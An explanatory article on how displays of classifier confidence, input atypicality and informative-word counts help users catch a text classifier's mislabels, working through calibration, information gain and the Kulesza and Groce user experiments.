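# Showing a text classifier's confidence, unusual inputs and supporting words: what user experiments found about catching its mistakes

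## The problem of checking a classifier without an answer key

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter uses two labels, while programs that file email into folders or sort interview transcripts into themes use more. Every classifier gets some labels wrong, and its user usually does not know which. Researchers have run controlled experiments on three kinds of display that might help users find the mistakes. The first shows how confident the classifier is in each label, the second shows how much a text differs from the training data, and the third shows which words, or how many, support the label.

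In *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* (2011), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues gave people a program that had sorted newsgroup messages (posts to public discussion boards) into four topics: cars, motorcycles, computers and religion. Each batch held 200 messages and the program was 85% accurate, so 30 labels were wrong. Someone who reads all 200 messages carefully will probably find most of the 30, but then the program has saved them no work. The practical question is how many of the 30 a person can find by reading far fewer messages.

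### Training data, confidence and calibration

The program in this example learned from 120 correctly labeled messages, 30 for each topic. A learning algorithm picks up regularities in such training data. If "helmet" appears mostly in the motorcycle messages, the program becomes more likely to label a new message containing that word Motorcycles, even if a racing driver wrote it about cars. *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014), a longer follow-up to the 2011 paper, lists the usual reasons for mistakes: noise in the training data, too few examples, a model too simple to separate the labels, and training examples that do not resemble what users receive.

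Most text classifiers work in two steps, as *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) describes. A model assigns a probability to every possible label, then a rule picks the most probable label. Suppose a message gets 0.55 for Motorcycles, 0.35 for Cars, 0.06 for Computers and 0.04 for Religion. The classifier labels it Motorcycles, with a confidence of 0.55.

Whether 0.55 means anything depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of labels that are right at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, a perfectly calibrated classifier satisfies

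P(label is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each gap by the group's share of all predictions. Suppose that 120 of the 200 messages have an average confidence of 0.95 and 108 of those labels are right (90%), while the other 80 have an average confidence of 0.80 and 62 are right (77.5%). The gaps are 0.05 and 0.025, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.04. Although this error is small, 12 of the 30 wrong labels are in the high-confidence group, where a person guided by confidence would look last. Groce and colleagues call a wrong label with high confidence a surprise failure.

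Real classifiers often do worse than 4%. Guo and colleagues found that large neural networks were more accurate than older, smaller ones but also more overconfident. Their explanation is that once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, training can still reduce the error score by pushing confidence up. Language models used as classifiers have the same problem. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) measured an average calibration error of 12.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18.3% for the smaller Phi-4-mini. A separate correcting model reduced these errors to 4.5% and 6.1%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found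 that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

Relying on a model's stated confidence can make results less accurate. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had a language model score sentences from the US central bank's meeting minutes for how strongly they favoured tight monetary policy, then related the scores to inflation. Human labels gave a slope of 0.0855, and the model's labels gave 0.0477. Using only the model's labels with stated confidence above 90 out of 100 gave 0.0261, which was further from the human result than using all of them.

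Good calibration is also not enough to find mistakes. Someone looking for errors most needs wrong labels to get lower confidence than right ones. A classifier that gave all 200 messages a confidence of 0.85 would be perfectly calibrated on this batch, but its confidence values would not help locate the 30 errors. Wang and colleagues found something similar in practice, where several standard corrections cut calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03 largely by squeezing all the confidence values into a narrow band.

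### The user as the only judge

Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on texts whose correct labels they already know, but a user's own messages come without those labels. Many assistants also keep learning from their user's corrections, so after a month the program may differ from the one the developers evaluated. In some cases, only the user can judge whether a label is right. Groce and colleagues give the example of a phone that classifies incoming messages by whether they should interrupt its owner. They therefore define a test as the user's explicit decision that a label is right or wrong, and a failure as a test in which the user decides that it is wrong.

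Experiments need an answer key to count the mistakes participants miss. Kulesza and colleagues treated the newsgroup where the author posted each message as its correct topic. This makes scoring possible but the task somewhat less realistic. Groce and colleagues concede that topic is partly subjective and that the messages, written in 1994, contain references younger participants may not have understood. A participant could be marked wrong for rejecting a label even with a defensible reason.

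Checking labels resembles active learning, a way of training classifiers with fewer labelled examples. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) describes how the current model selects new examples for a person to label, such as those it is most uncertain about, and developers usually train a new model between rounds. The system starts this exchange and chooses the examples that will teach it the most, with the aim of producing a better classifier. A user checking a classifier may look at the same uncertain messages, but the user starts the exchange and wants to see failures and learn where the classifier is reliable.

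Marking a classifier's labels right or wrong also produces new training data, but it is a slow way to improve the classifier. Participants in the 2011 experiment labelled an average of 55 messages in a ten-minute session, and retraining on those labels raised accuracy by only 3%. Kulesza and colleagues cite another study in which people spent ten minutes telling a classifier which words go with which label, and about 32 words or phrases raised accuracy by 5%.

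### Measuring whether people catch mistakes

The most direct measure of success is the error detection rate, the share of the classifier's wrong labels that the user rejects. A user who rejects 12 of 30 wrong labels has a rate of 40%. Accepting the other 18 is called overreliance, and rejecting a correct label is called underreliance. Both terms describe what people do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates overreliance from trust because a person can distrust a system and still accept its wrong output.

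Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. Consider three people judging the same 200 labels:

| What the person does | Judgements that are correct | Labels accepted | Error detection rate | Right labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 170 of 200 (85%) | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Rejects 12 wrong labels and no right ones | 182 of 200 (91%) | 94% | 40% | 0 |
| Rejects all 30 wrong labels and 30 right ones | 170 of 200 (85%) | 70% | 100% | 30 |

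The first person did nothing and the third caught every mistake, yet both score 85%, because the third also changed labels that were correct. Which of them did better depends on how harmful a missed mistake is compared with a needless correction, but accuracy counts the two equally. The problem gets worse as the classifier improves, because a person who never checks a classifier with 98% accuracy is still right 98% of the time.

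Researchers nonetheless report accuracy more often than any other measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, chosen because they measured reliance with some care. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance and 8 underreliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the system. This measure has the same weakness as accuracy because it counts agreement with right and wrong labels alike.

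Time matters because checking is only worthwhile if it takes less time than labelling the messages by hand. Random checking provides a baseline. A person who reads 50 of the 200 messages, picked at random, can expect to see seven or eight of the 30 wrong labels, so even perfect judgement gives a detection rate of about 25%. A display that puts more wrong labels among the first 50 makes a higher rate possible without any extra reading.

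Satisfaction is what users report about their experience. Kulesza and colleagues, for instance, asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale how much each version of the program had helped them find its mistakes. Such ratings help indicate whether people would choose to use a display, but they are weak evidence that it works because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, people can express high trust in a system that merely agrees with them.

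### What people infer from the mistakes they notice

Without an answer key, people judge a classifier's quality partly from the mistakes they happen to notice. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) tested how wrong this impression can be. They used single sentences from descriptions of a laptop or a jacket that someone wanted to buy. The writers had been told which product to describe, so the correct label did not depend on anyone's later opinion.

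First, 54 people labelled the sentences unaided. Everyone correctly labelled the "easy" sentences, such as one asking for pockets and a hood. Around 70–80% got the "difficult" ones right. Only 40–60%, about what guessing would give, correctly labelled the "impossible" ones, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

The main experiment had 225 participants in five groups of 45. Each participant saw 30 sentences with a label attached and said whether each label was correct. The researchers had written the labels by hand to control where the mistakes fell, but did not tell participants whether a person or a program had produced them. Three groups saw the same sentences, ten of each kind, with eight wrong labels, so the fictional classifier was 73% accurate. A fourth group saw these sentences with every label correct, and a fifth saw 30 easy sentences, also labeled correctly. Afterwards participants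 estimated how many labels had been right.

| Where the mistakes fell | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Labels accepted | Wrong labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight easy sentences | 73% | 66% | 64% | about 99% |
| Eight difficult sentences | 73% | 73% | 79% | at most 53% |
| Eight impossible sentences | 73% | 78% | 86% | at most 41% |
| None, mixed sentences | 100% | 82% | 89% | – |
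| None, easy sentences only | 100% | 95% | 99% | – |

The last column follows from the published agreement rates. On the impossible sentences, for example, participants accepted an average of 67% of the ten labels, only two of which were right. Even if they always accepted those two, they also accepted an average of 4.7 of the eight wrong labels, so they caught at most 41% of the wrong ones.

Classifiers of equal accuracy therefore seemed significantly different to participants, and the one whose mistakes were hardest to see seemed best. The middle group perhaps shows most clearly that people can have a fair idea of how many labels are wrong even when they are poor at identifying which ones. Its average estimate was exactly right, yet its members missed about half of the wrong labels and also rejected some correct ones on the impossible sentences.

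These participants judged every label, so they did not miss errors by skipping messages. Several wrote that they had agreed when in doubt. The displayed label also seems to have swayed them. About 20–30% of people working unaided chose the wrong label for a difficult sentence, but about half accepted that label when it was already shown. This comparison is rough because the figures come from two samples, and as few as ten people rated a given sentence in the first round. If it is even partly right, pointing out a wrong label to people will not always be enough, and they may also need evidence for judging it.

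The design was artificial in other ways. There were only two labels and one subject, and participants had to answer yes or no. Unlike in the experiment, a real classifier would spread its mistakes over all three kinds of sentence. The effects may be larger or smaller in other tasks.

One later experiment did not find the expected larger drop in reliance after obvious mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and failed on 10%, 30% or 50% of them, with the failures on either simple or complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the failure rate rose, but failures on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on complex ones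 (23 against 25 cents). The result may differ from earlier ones because drawing diagrams is a different task and a bid is not an estimate of accuracy. A simpler possible reason is that participants saw a summary of the tool's results, including the percentage of errors, before bidding, so they did not have to notice the mistakes to know how many there were.

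## How the three scores are computed and which mistakes they bring up

Kulesza and colleagues built three versions of their program, each using a different score to suggest which messages the user should check first. The scores were confidence, atypicality (how unlike the training data a message is) and the relevant-word count (how many especially informative words it contains). Every version put a green square beside each unchecked message. The green was stronger when a mistake was more likely according to the score, and a small drawing inside the square showed the reason. Users could sort the list by these squares or check any message they liked.

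In an early design, the list re-sorted whenever the scores changed, so marking one message could move others off the screen. The final version re-sorted only when the user clicked a column heading.

### Confidence and the pie chart

The confidence score for a message x has the simplest formula of the three:

confidence(x) = the largest value of P(label | x) among all the labels

The program suggests messages with the lowest confidence first. With four topics, confidence cannot fall below 0.25, because four probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be smaller than that. The program shows confidence as a pie chart with one slice per topic. Four equal slices mean that the classifier found all topics equally likely, while a single slice that nearly fills the pie means high confidence.

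The pie chart contains more information than the confidence score. The earlier message, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35, 0.06 and 0.04, has the same confidence and place in the ranking as a message with probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. But only the first message's pie chart shows a single serious alternative, which could help someone choosing the right label.

How a classifier computes its probabilities depends on the learning algorithm. Naive Bayes multiplies together the frequencies of the message's words in the training messages for a topic, as if each word were independent evidence. A support vector machine, which the 2011 prototype used, finds boundaries that separate the training messages of different topics by as wide a gap as possible. It outputs a message's position relative to those boundaries, which a further calculation converts into probabilities. Groce and colleagues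 used the conversion that came with their software. With both algorithms, low confidence mostly identifies ambiguous messages, which lie close to a boundary between two topics.

Confidence is also cheap, since most classifiers compute it anyway, but poor calibration can make it misleading.

### Atypicality and the fishbowl

Atypicality is based on the idea that a classifier is less likely to label a message correctly if its training data contained nothing similar. The score does not use the classifier's output. This display is called Similarity in the 2011 paper and COS-DIST, short for cosine distance, in the 2014 paper.

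To compare two messages, the program turns each into a list of numbers, with one position for every word in the vocabulary. In the simplest version, the number is 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. Such a list defines a direction in a space with as many dimensions as there are words, and messages that share many words point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between them measures this. In the notation of the online textbook from Stanford NLP, a language-processing research group, the formula is a dot product divided by two lengths:

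cos(x, t) = (x · t) / (|x| |t|)

The dot product x · t multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results, so with ones and zeros it is the number of words the two messages share. The length |x| is the square root of the number of different words in the message. If a message of 4 different words and a message of 25 different words share 2 words, their cosine is 2 / √(4 × 25) = 0.2. Dividing by the lengths keeps long messages from seeming similar to everything just because they contain many words. The cosine ranges from 0 for messages with no words in common to 1 for identical messages.

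Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, or 0.8 in this case. The atypicality of a message is its average cosine distance to all n training messages:

atypicality(x) = (1/n) × the sum of [1 − cos(x, t)] over all training messages t

The program suggests the messages with the highest scores first. It draws each score as a fishbowl, with more water for more unusual messages. Groce and colleagues also tried Euclidean (straight-line) distance and got almost identical results.

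Averaging over the whole training set can give a high score to a text that closely resembles several training texts. For any new message in the newsgroup experiment, 90 of the 120 training messages were about other topics. A post full of motorcycle jargon is far from all 90, which can raise its score even if several of the 30 motorcycle messages are very similar to it. Newer measures often avoid this by comparing a text only with its nearest neighbours in the training data.

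### Information gain and the number from 0 to 20

The third display is a number showing how many of the 20 most informative words the message contains. The 2011 paper calls it Relevance and the 2014 paper calls it LEAST-RELEVANT. The program suggests messages with the lowest numbers first. A message with none of these words may not contain enough information for the classifier to label it correctly.

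"Informative" has an exact meaning here. The program scores words by information gain, which Forman (2003), in *An Extensive Empirical Study of Feature Selection Metrics for Text Classification*, describes as the decrease in entropy from knowing whether the word is present. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If topics have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

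With 30 training messages in each of four topics, someone who has to guess the topic of a randomly chosen message faces an entropy of 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. The information gain of a word w is the average reduction in this uncertainty. Westlake NLP's *Using Information Theory* gives the version for any number of topics, which amounts to

IG(w) = H(topic) − [P(w) × H(topic | w present) + P(no w) × H(topic | w absent)]

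Suppose that "helmet" appears in 15 of the 30 motorcycle messages and nowhere else. When the word is present, the topic is certain, so the entropy is 0. When it is absent, 105 messages remain, 15 about motorcycles and 30 about each other topic, with an entropy of 1.95 bits. The information gain is 2 − (0.125 × 0 + 0.875 × 1.95) = 0.29 bits. A word that appears equally often in every topic has a gain of 0. If "sidecar" appears in 3 motorcycle messages and nowhere else, it identifies the topic perfectly but has a gain of only 0.05 bits because it is rare.

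A word's score also depends on the size of the topic. Stanford NLP's *Mutual information* applies the same calculation to the word "export" and the topic "poultry" in about 802,000 Reuters news stories. The word occurs in 49 of the 190 poultry stories (26%) but in only 3.4% of the others. Its score is still only 0.00011 bits. Poultry stories are so rare that someone who always guessed "not poultry" would nearly always be right, so the word can remove very little uncertainty. A single list of 20 words for all topics can therefore contain no words for a small topic, and correct labels for that topic would then look suspicious.

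Kulesza and colleagues say they took the 20 words from the classifier's training messages, whereas Groce and colleagues say they calculated the words' information gain "over the entire universe of instances". Calculating information gain requires correct labels, which researchers with an answer key have for every message but a user's program has only for its training data. If the 2014 tests used the correct labels of the test messages, their results for this score may be slightly too favourable. Removing rare words before splitting off the training data leaks some information about the test messages, but Forman accepts this, partly because it does not use their labels.

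Groce and colleagues chose a short list because they also wanted to let users supply the words themselves. The short list gives the score only 21 possible values, so many messages tie. The count also isn't adjusted for length, so a two-line message will usually rank as more suspicious than a long one.

### One example scored three ways

A small fictitious example shows how much the rankings can differ. The classifier again has 120 training messages, 30 per topic. To keep the arithmetic simple, each contains exactly 25 different words after the program drops numbers and very common words such as "the" and "after". Three new messages arrive:

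- "Engine, oil and brakes after 9,000 miles?", from a motorcyclist
- "Karting helmet: visor fogging", from a racing driver writing about cars
- "Can anyone recommend a guide? Thanks", from someone who wants help with reading the Bible

Each leaves four words. The table gives the number of training messages that contain each word.

| Word | Cars | Motorcycles | Computers | Religion | Total | Information gain (bits) |
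|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engine | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0.215 |
| oil | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.138 |
| brakes | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0.108 |
| miles | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 0.095 |
| helmet | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.294 |
| visor | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.034 |
| karting, fogging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| anyone | 9 | 8 | 15 | 6 | 38 | 0.041 |
| recommend | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 0.019 |
| guide | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0.021 |
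| thanks | 7 | 6 | 15 | 4 | 32 | 0.069 |

To calculate confidence, a Naive Bayes classifier, for example, adds 1 to every count so that a single unseen word does not rule out a topic, then multiplies the counts for each topic. For the engine message, Cars gets 13 × 8 × 7 × 10 = 7,280, Motorcycles gets 11 × 9 × 7 × 9 = 6,237, and the other two topics get 2 each. Cars has the highest score and 54% of the total, so the classifier labels the message Cars with a confidence of 0.54.

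Atypicality is just as easy to compute here, because each new message has 4 words and each training message has 25, which makes every cosine the number of shared words divided by 10. The words of the engine message occur 68 times in total across the 120 training messages, so the average cosine is 68 / (10 × 120) = 0.057 and the average distance is 0.943.

For the relevant-word count, suppose the twentieth word on the list has an information gain of 0.08 bits. The list then includes "engine", "oil", "brakes", "miles" and "helmet", but not "thanks", whose information gain is slightly too low.

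| Message | Label given | Correct topic | Confidence | Atypicality | Relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, oil and brakes | Cars | Motorcycles | 0.54 (1st) | 0.943 (2nd) | 4 (3rd) |
| Karting helmet | Motorcycles | Cars | 0.94 (3rd) | 0.986 (1st) | 1 (2nd) |
| Recommend a guide | Computers | Religion | 0.86 (2nd) | 0.926 (3rd) | 0 (1st) |

The numbers in brackets give the order in which the user would check the messages under each score. All three labels are wrong, and each score ranks a different message first.

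The engine message is ambiguous, and confidence detects ambiguity. The word count misses it because the count does not record which topic each word supports. The message's four informative words rule out computers and religion but barely help to distinguish cars from motorcycles.

In the karting message, the classifier recognises only two words, and both point to motorcycles. Confidence is high because nothing in the training data suggests another topic. But half the message is new to the classifier, which the atypicality score reflects.

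The words in the guide message are common everywhere and somewhat more common in requests for computer help. Naive Bayes treats "anyone" and "thanks" as independent, although polite requests often contain both, so it reaches a confidence of 0.86 from very little evidence. The message is not unusual either, because many training messages contain the same words, so only the word count ranks it first.

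The atypicality values also fall in a narrow range, from 0.926 to 0.986. Most pairs of short texts share few words, so their average cosine distances tend to be close to 1. A fishbowl that showed these values directly would look almost full for every message, so the display has to stretch the scale to be useful.

A real message from the newsgroup experiment scored much like the guide message. Someone had asked the religion group for information about a missionary aviation organisation, and the classifier labelled the post Computers. On a scale where 1 is the most urgent, Groce and colleagues report a priority of 0.14 by confidence, 0.58 by atypicality and 1.00 by relevant-word count. The post was short and contained none of the 20 words, and the classifier assigned the wrong label with high confidence.

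### Tests against answer keys

The researchers tested the rankings without users before asking people to use the displays. Kulesza and colleagues started with five candidate methods and kept the three that did best. Groce and colleagues later published a much larger set of tests, in which an answer key took the place of a user who always judges correctly. This setup measures the quality of the suggestions separately from how people respond to them.

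They used three collections of labelled text that were standard in research at the time:

- 20 Newsgroups: 11,293 posts in 20 groups, some with overlapping subjects, so that many messages are ambiguous
- Reuters: 5,485 news stories from the eight most common categories, an easy case with plenty of examples of each
- Enron: 3,672 emails of one employee, in 25 categories that range from about 10 messages to more than 1,000

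For each collection, the researchers drew 20 random training sets of each size from 100 to 2,000 items, in steps of 100. They trained a Naive Bayes classifier and a support vector machine on each set, for a total of 2,400 classifiers. They then used each ranking to select lists of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 messages from the remaining items, and measured the share of each list that was misclassified. For a random list, this share would on average equal the classifier's error rate.

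All three scores found significantly more failures than random selection in all six combinations of collection and algorithm. Confidence found the most in five of them, with atypicality second. For Naive Bayes on the Enron emails, atypicality found the most and confidence was second. The relevant-word count was third in all six.

On the Reuters stories, the support vector machine trained on 2,000 items was wrong only 3.5% of the time, yet 63% of the stories selected for low confidence were misclassified. A user who read 25 random stories would probably find one mistake or none, while a user who read the 25 with the lowest confidence would find about 16. Confidence worked almost as well for very accurate classifiers as for poor ones, which is useful because an accurate classifier's mistakes are especially hard to find by chance.

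However, that 63% is not the share of all mistakes that the list catches. After training, 3,485 Reuters stories remained, and an error rate of 3.5% implies about 122 mistakes among them, so a list with 16 of these covers only about 13%. The ranking ensures that users spend little time on correct labels, but a short list still leaves out most of the mistakes. Groce and colleagues accepted short lists because earlier research on spreadsheets suggested that ordinary users will check only a few results, perhaps fewer than ten.

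They also tested two strategies that people might adopt without guidance. One selected the most typical messages of each topic, those closest to the average of all messages with that correct label. The other selected the messages with the most relevant words, the reverse of the relevant-word count. Neither usually did better than random selection, and sometimes they did significantly worse. Even a poor classifier gets typical messages full of keywords right, so a user who checks a few clear examples of each topic will see mostly correct labels and may overestimate the classifier.

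Near-copies of the same mistake do not explain why the successful lists contained so many failures. If a classifier mislabels 20 almost identical advertisements, the user learns of only one kind of mistake from a list of all 20. To check for this, Groce and colleagues kept just the highest-ranked message from each group of similar ones and filled the list with messages from further down. The share of failures fell moderately at worst and sometimes rose slightly.

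### Surprise failures

Confidence did badly at finding surprise failures, which are wrong labels that the classifier assigned with high confidence. Groce and colleagues consider these failures especially important because they can reveal a larger problem, such as a gap in the training data or a false assumption in the model.

Ranking stories from least to most confident usually misses the classifier's confident mistakes, because it puts them near the end of the list. Suppose that 40 of the 3,485 Reuters stories have a confidence below 0.5. A list of the 25 least confident stories then contains none above 0.5, however many of those are wrong. Listing the most confident stories first does not help either, because most labels with very high confidence are right.

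No natural cutoff separates high confidence from low, so Groce and colleagues varied the threshold. For each threshold, they counted how many of the selected messages the classifier had mislabeled with confidence above it. They treated 0.5 as the lowest reasonable threshold because below that, by the classifier's own estimate, the label is more likely wrong than right. The published results are for classifiers trained on 2,000 items.

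As the threshold rose, confidence lost all its effectiveness, and it did so sooner with support vector machines than with Naive Bayes. The researchers suggest this is because Naive Bayes tends to be overconfident. If few messages have low confidence, even a list of the least confident ones will include some with fairly high values.

The other two scores did better in several cases:

| Collection and classifier | Most failures overall | Atypicality on surprise failures | Relevant-word count on surprise failures |
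|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, support vector machine | Confidence | Better than random at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 | No significant gain reported |
| 20 Newsgroups, Naive Bayes | Confidence | Poor | Better than random at some thresholds |
| Reuters, support vector machine | Confidence | Better than random at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 | No significant gain reported |
| Reuters, Naive Bayes | Confidence | Not significantly better throughout | No significant gain reported |
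| Enron, support vector machine | Confidence | Not significantly better throughout | No significant gain reported |
| Enron, Naive Bayes | Atypicality | Better than random at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 | Better than random at some thresholds |

This contradicted the researchers' prediction. They had expected atypicality to have the same weakness as confidence, because they thought a classifier should be unsure about unusual messages, and they had designed the relevant-word count specifically to find surprise failures. But atypicality did significantly better than the word count in three of the six combinations and worse in one.

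This is probably because a message can be unusual without being ambiguous, like the one about the karting helmet. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each label. An ambiguity score is high along the boundary between the crescents and low elsewhere, including in empty regions far from any training example. A score based on distance from the training data is high in those regions but can miss mistakes near the boundary.

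Language models can have a similar problem with unusual inputs. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) examined models trained to predict their own accuracy. On questions similar to those in training, the models' confidence tracked how often they were right, but on dissimilar questions it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer, and a model can consistently give a wrong answer.

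The exception in the table, 20 Newsgroups with Naive Bayes, fits this account only in part. Groce and colleagues suggest that the newsgroups overlap so much that most failures are ambiguous messages near a boundary, while the most unusual messages may lie well inside the correct region. But overlap alone cannot explain the exception, because atypicality worked well for the support vector machine trained on the same newsgroups. The overconfidence of Naive Bayes may turn ambiguous messages into surprise failures. If so, only the support vector machine's surprise failures tend to be unusual messages. The published tests do not show whether this explanation is correct.

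The best score therefore depends on which mistakes matter. Groce and colleagues thought atypicality might be the best single choice for someone who cares about surprise failures as well as the total number found. Confidence is better for finding as many mistakes as possible in a short list. The scores could also complement each other. The researchers proposed combining them with a weighted average or a vote but did not test this.

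### The same question for neural classifiers

These results are for classifiers that were common in the early 2010s. Both algorithms worked on word counts or similar features, and neither was a neural network. No classifier was trained on more than 2,000 items. The rankings can work with almost any classifier, but their relative success may differ with other types.

Li and colleagues ran comparable tests on BERT, a neural network for language. One version sorted 7,600 news items into four topics with 93% accuracy, and another sorted 70,000 encyclopedia entries into 14 categories with 99% accuracy. The researchers ranked every item and measured how early the failures appeared, rather than counting the failures in a short list. In a random order, the average failure would be halfway down the list. Putting the least confident predictions first moved it to about 15% of the way down for the news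 items and 9% for the encyclopedia entries. When the researchers added typing errors and faulty automatic corrections to the texts, these figures rose to 27% and 19%. Confidence was therefore still a strong guide, but a weaker one when the texts no longer resembled the training data.

Scores based on distance from the training data did little better than a random order in most of these tests. This is weaker evidence against atypicality than it seems, because the experiment converted the distances into a measure of how varied the selected items were instead of putting the most distant items first. A new score that combined ambiguity with atypicality did better than confidence on both collections. It placed the average failure about 14% of the way down the list for the news items, a small gain over confidence, and 4% of the way down for the encyclopedia entries. When the two parts were given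 different weights, ambiguity provided most of the benefit, and adding a smaller amount of atypicality usually gave the best results.

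## The experiment that compared the three displays

Real users, unlike the simulated user in the tests against answer keys, may ignore a display, misunderstand it, or follow it to a wrong label and accept the label anyway. Kulesza and colleagues therefore had 48 people use all three displays and a version of the program with none, and counted the wrong labels the participants found. Groce and colleagues republished the results in 2014 with a longer discussion of their limits.

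### Four sessions of ten minutes

The researchers advertised across their university and picked 48 people at random from those who replied. They chose 23 men and 25 women, all but eight of them students. None was majoring in computer science or had gone beyond an introductory course in it.

Each participant used four versions of the program, one with each display and a control with no display. People improve with practice and also tire, so the researchers balanced the order with a Latin square, in which each version comes first, second, third and last equally often.

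The researchers drew 1,000 newsgroup posts at random, 250 per topic, and split them into five sets of 200. One set was for practice. Each participant worked through the other four, one with each version, and the sets were paired with versions at random. Every set contained 30 wrong labels to find.

Participants first filled in a background questionnaire, followed a tutorial and practised. Then they had ten minutes to check labels for mistakes. They could mark a label as right, maybe right, maybe wrong or wrong. They could also pick a different topic from a list, which the program treated as rejecting the old label and approving the new one. After each session they rated the version they had just used, learned how the next one differed and practised again.

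In the control version, people could make the same marks and sort the list by any column, such as the date or subject, but they saw no green squares and had no column that ranked messages by how suspicious they were. The results are harder to interpret because the control also lacked inferred tests, the feature that copies a user's mark to similar messages.

### Failures found

| Version | Failures found (of 30) | Error detection rate | Session time per failure found |
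|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 12.2 | 41% | 49 seconds |
| Atypicality | 10.3 | 34% | 58 seconds |
| Relevant-word count | 10.0 | 33% | 60 seconds |
| Control | 6.5 | 22% | 92 seconds |

Participants found more failures with each of the three displays than with the control. If a display were no better than the control, a gap at least this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments (p < .001 for each display). When they saw the classifier's confidence, participants found nearly twice as many failures as with the control.

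They still missed almost 18 of the 30 wrong labels. If someone corrects 12 labels and accepts the rest, about 9% of the batch is still wrong, compared with 15% before checking and about 12% after ten minutes with the control. That may still be far too many errors for important work.

The last column of the table adds no information, because every session lasted ten minutes. The experiment did not measure how long people would need to find 20 or 25 of the failures. People using a ranking would probably slow down, since a good ranking puts the easiest finds first, whereas someone reading an unranked list should find failures at a fairly steady rate. The displays' lead after ten minutes could therefore shrink in a longer session. If someone eventually reads every message, a ranking mainly changes how soon they find the mistakes.

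### What participants did with the ten minutes

The published counts suggest that the displays raised the number of failures found by getting people to check different messages rather than more of them. With the three displays, participants approved an average of 42 labels per session, rejected 5 and changed the topic of 8, so they checked about 55 messages. The average over all sessions, including those with the control, was also 55. Allowing for rounding, participants must have checked between 52 and 56 messages with the control, about as many as with the displays.

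Among 55 messages picked at random, about eight would have wrong labels. Participants found 6.5 with the control, roughly as expected if they read messages in no useful order and judged most of them correctly.

The same counts suggest roughly why people missed failures when they had a display. Averaged over the three displays, participants found 10.8 of the 30 failures. Their approvals agreed with the answer key 92% of the time, so about 3 of their 42 approvals were mistakes. They therefore judged about 14 wrong labels, catching three quarters of them, and never judged the other 16 or so. More time or a better ranking might have helped with those 16. The three mistaken approvals are a different problem, because participants had the message in front of them and accepted the wrong label.

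These figures are approximate and based on the assumption that "failures found" means labels the participants rejected themselves, excluding inferred tests. The classifier also retrained on labels that participants approved, so it sometimes changed its labels during a session and may have corrected a few mistakes before anyone looked at them.

Participants rejected few correct labels. They made about 13.3 rejections per session, counting topic changes, and found 10.8 failures, leaving 2.5 rejections of labels that were correct according to the answer key. Much of this came from the "maybe wrong" marks, only 43% of which fell on wrong labels, compared with 77% of the definite "wrong" marks. In pilot interviews, people said they used "maybe wrong" as a reminder to come back to a message later. The researchers did not publish these figures for the control, so it is unclear whether a display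 that marks messages as suspicious also makes people reject more correct labels.

About a quarter of the labels that participants judged with a display were wrong, compared with 15% of the whole batch. The improvement was much smaller than in the tests without users, where most of the messages on the best short lists were failures. Groce and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between methods were considerably smaller with people. One reason is that when a batch has only 30 failures, no selection of 55 messages can contain more than 55% failures. Participants could also check any message, and many presumably did not follow the ranking closely.

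Kulesza and colleagues report further evidence that the displays made checking more productive. With the displays, participants who did more checks found more failures, about 0.8 more for every ten extra checks. With the control, the increase was 0.3 and was not statistically significant (p = .218).

However, a significant relationship in one condition but not in another does not show that the two conditions differ. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, illustrates this with p-values of 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, and 0.005, which they would consider strong evidence. The two results are only about 1.5 standard errors apart (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). If they come from two separate experiments of the same size, the gap is even weaker evidence of a difference, because both results contain chance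 error.

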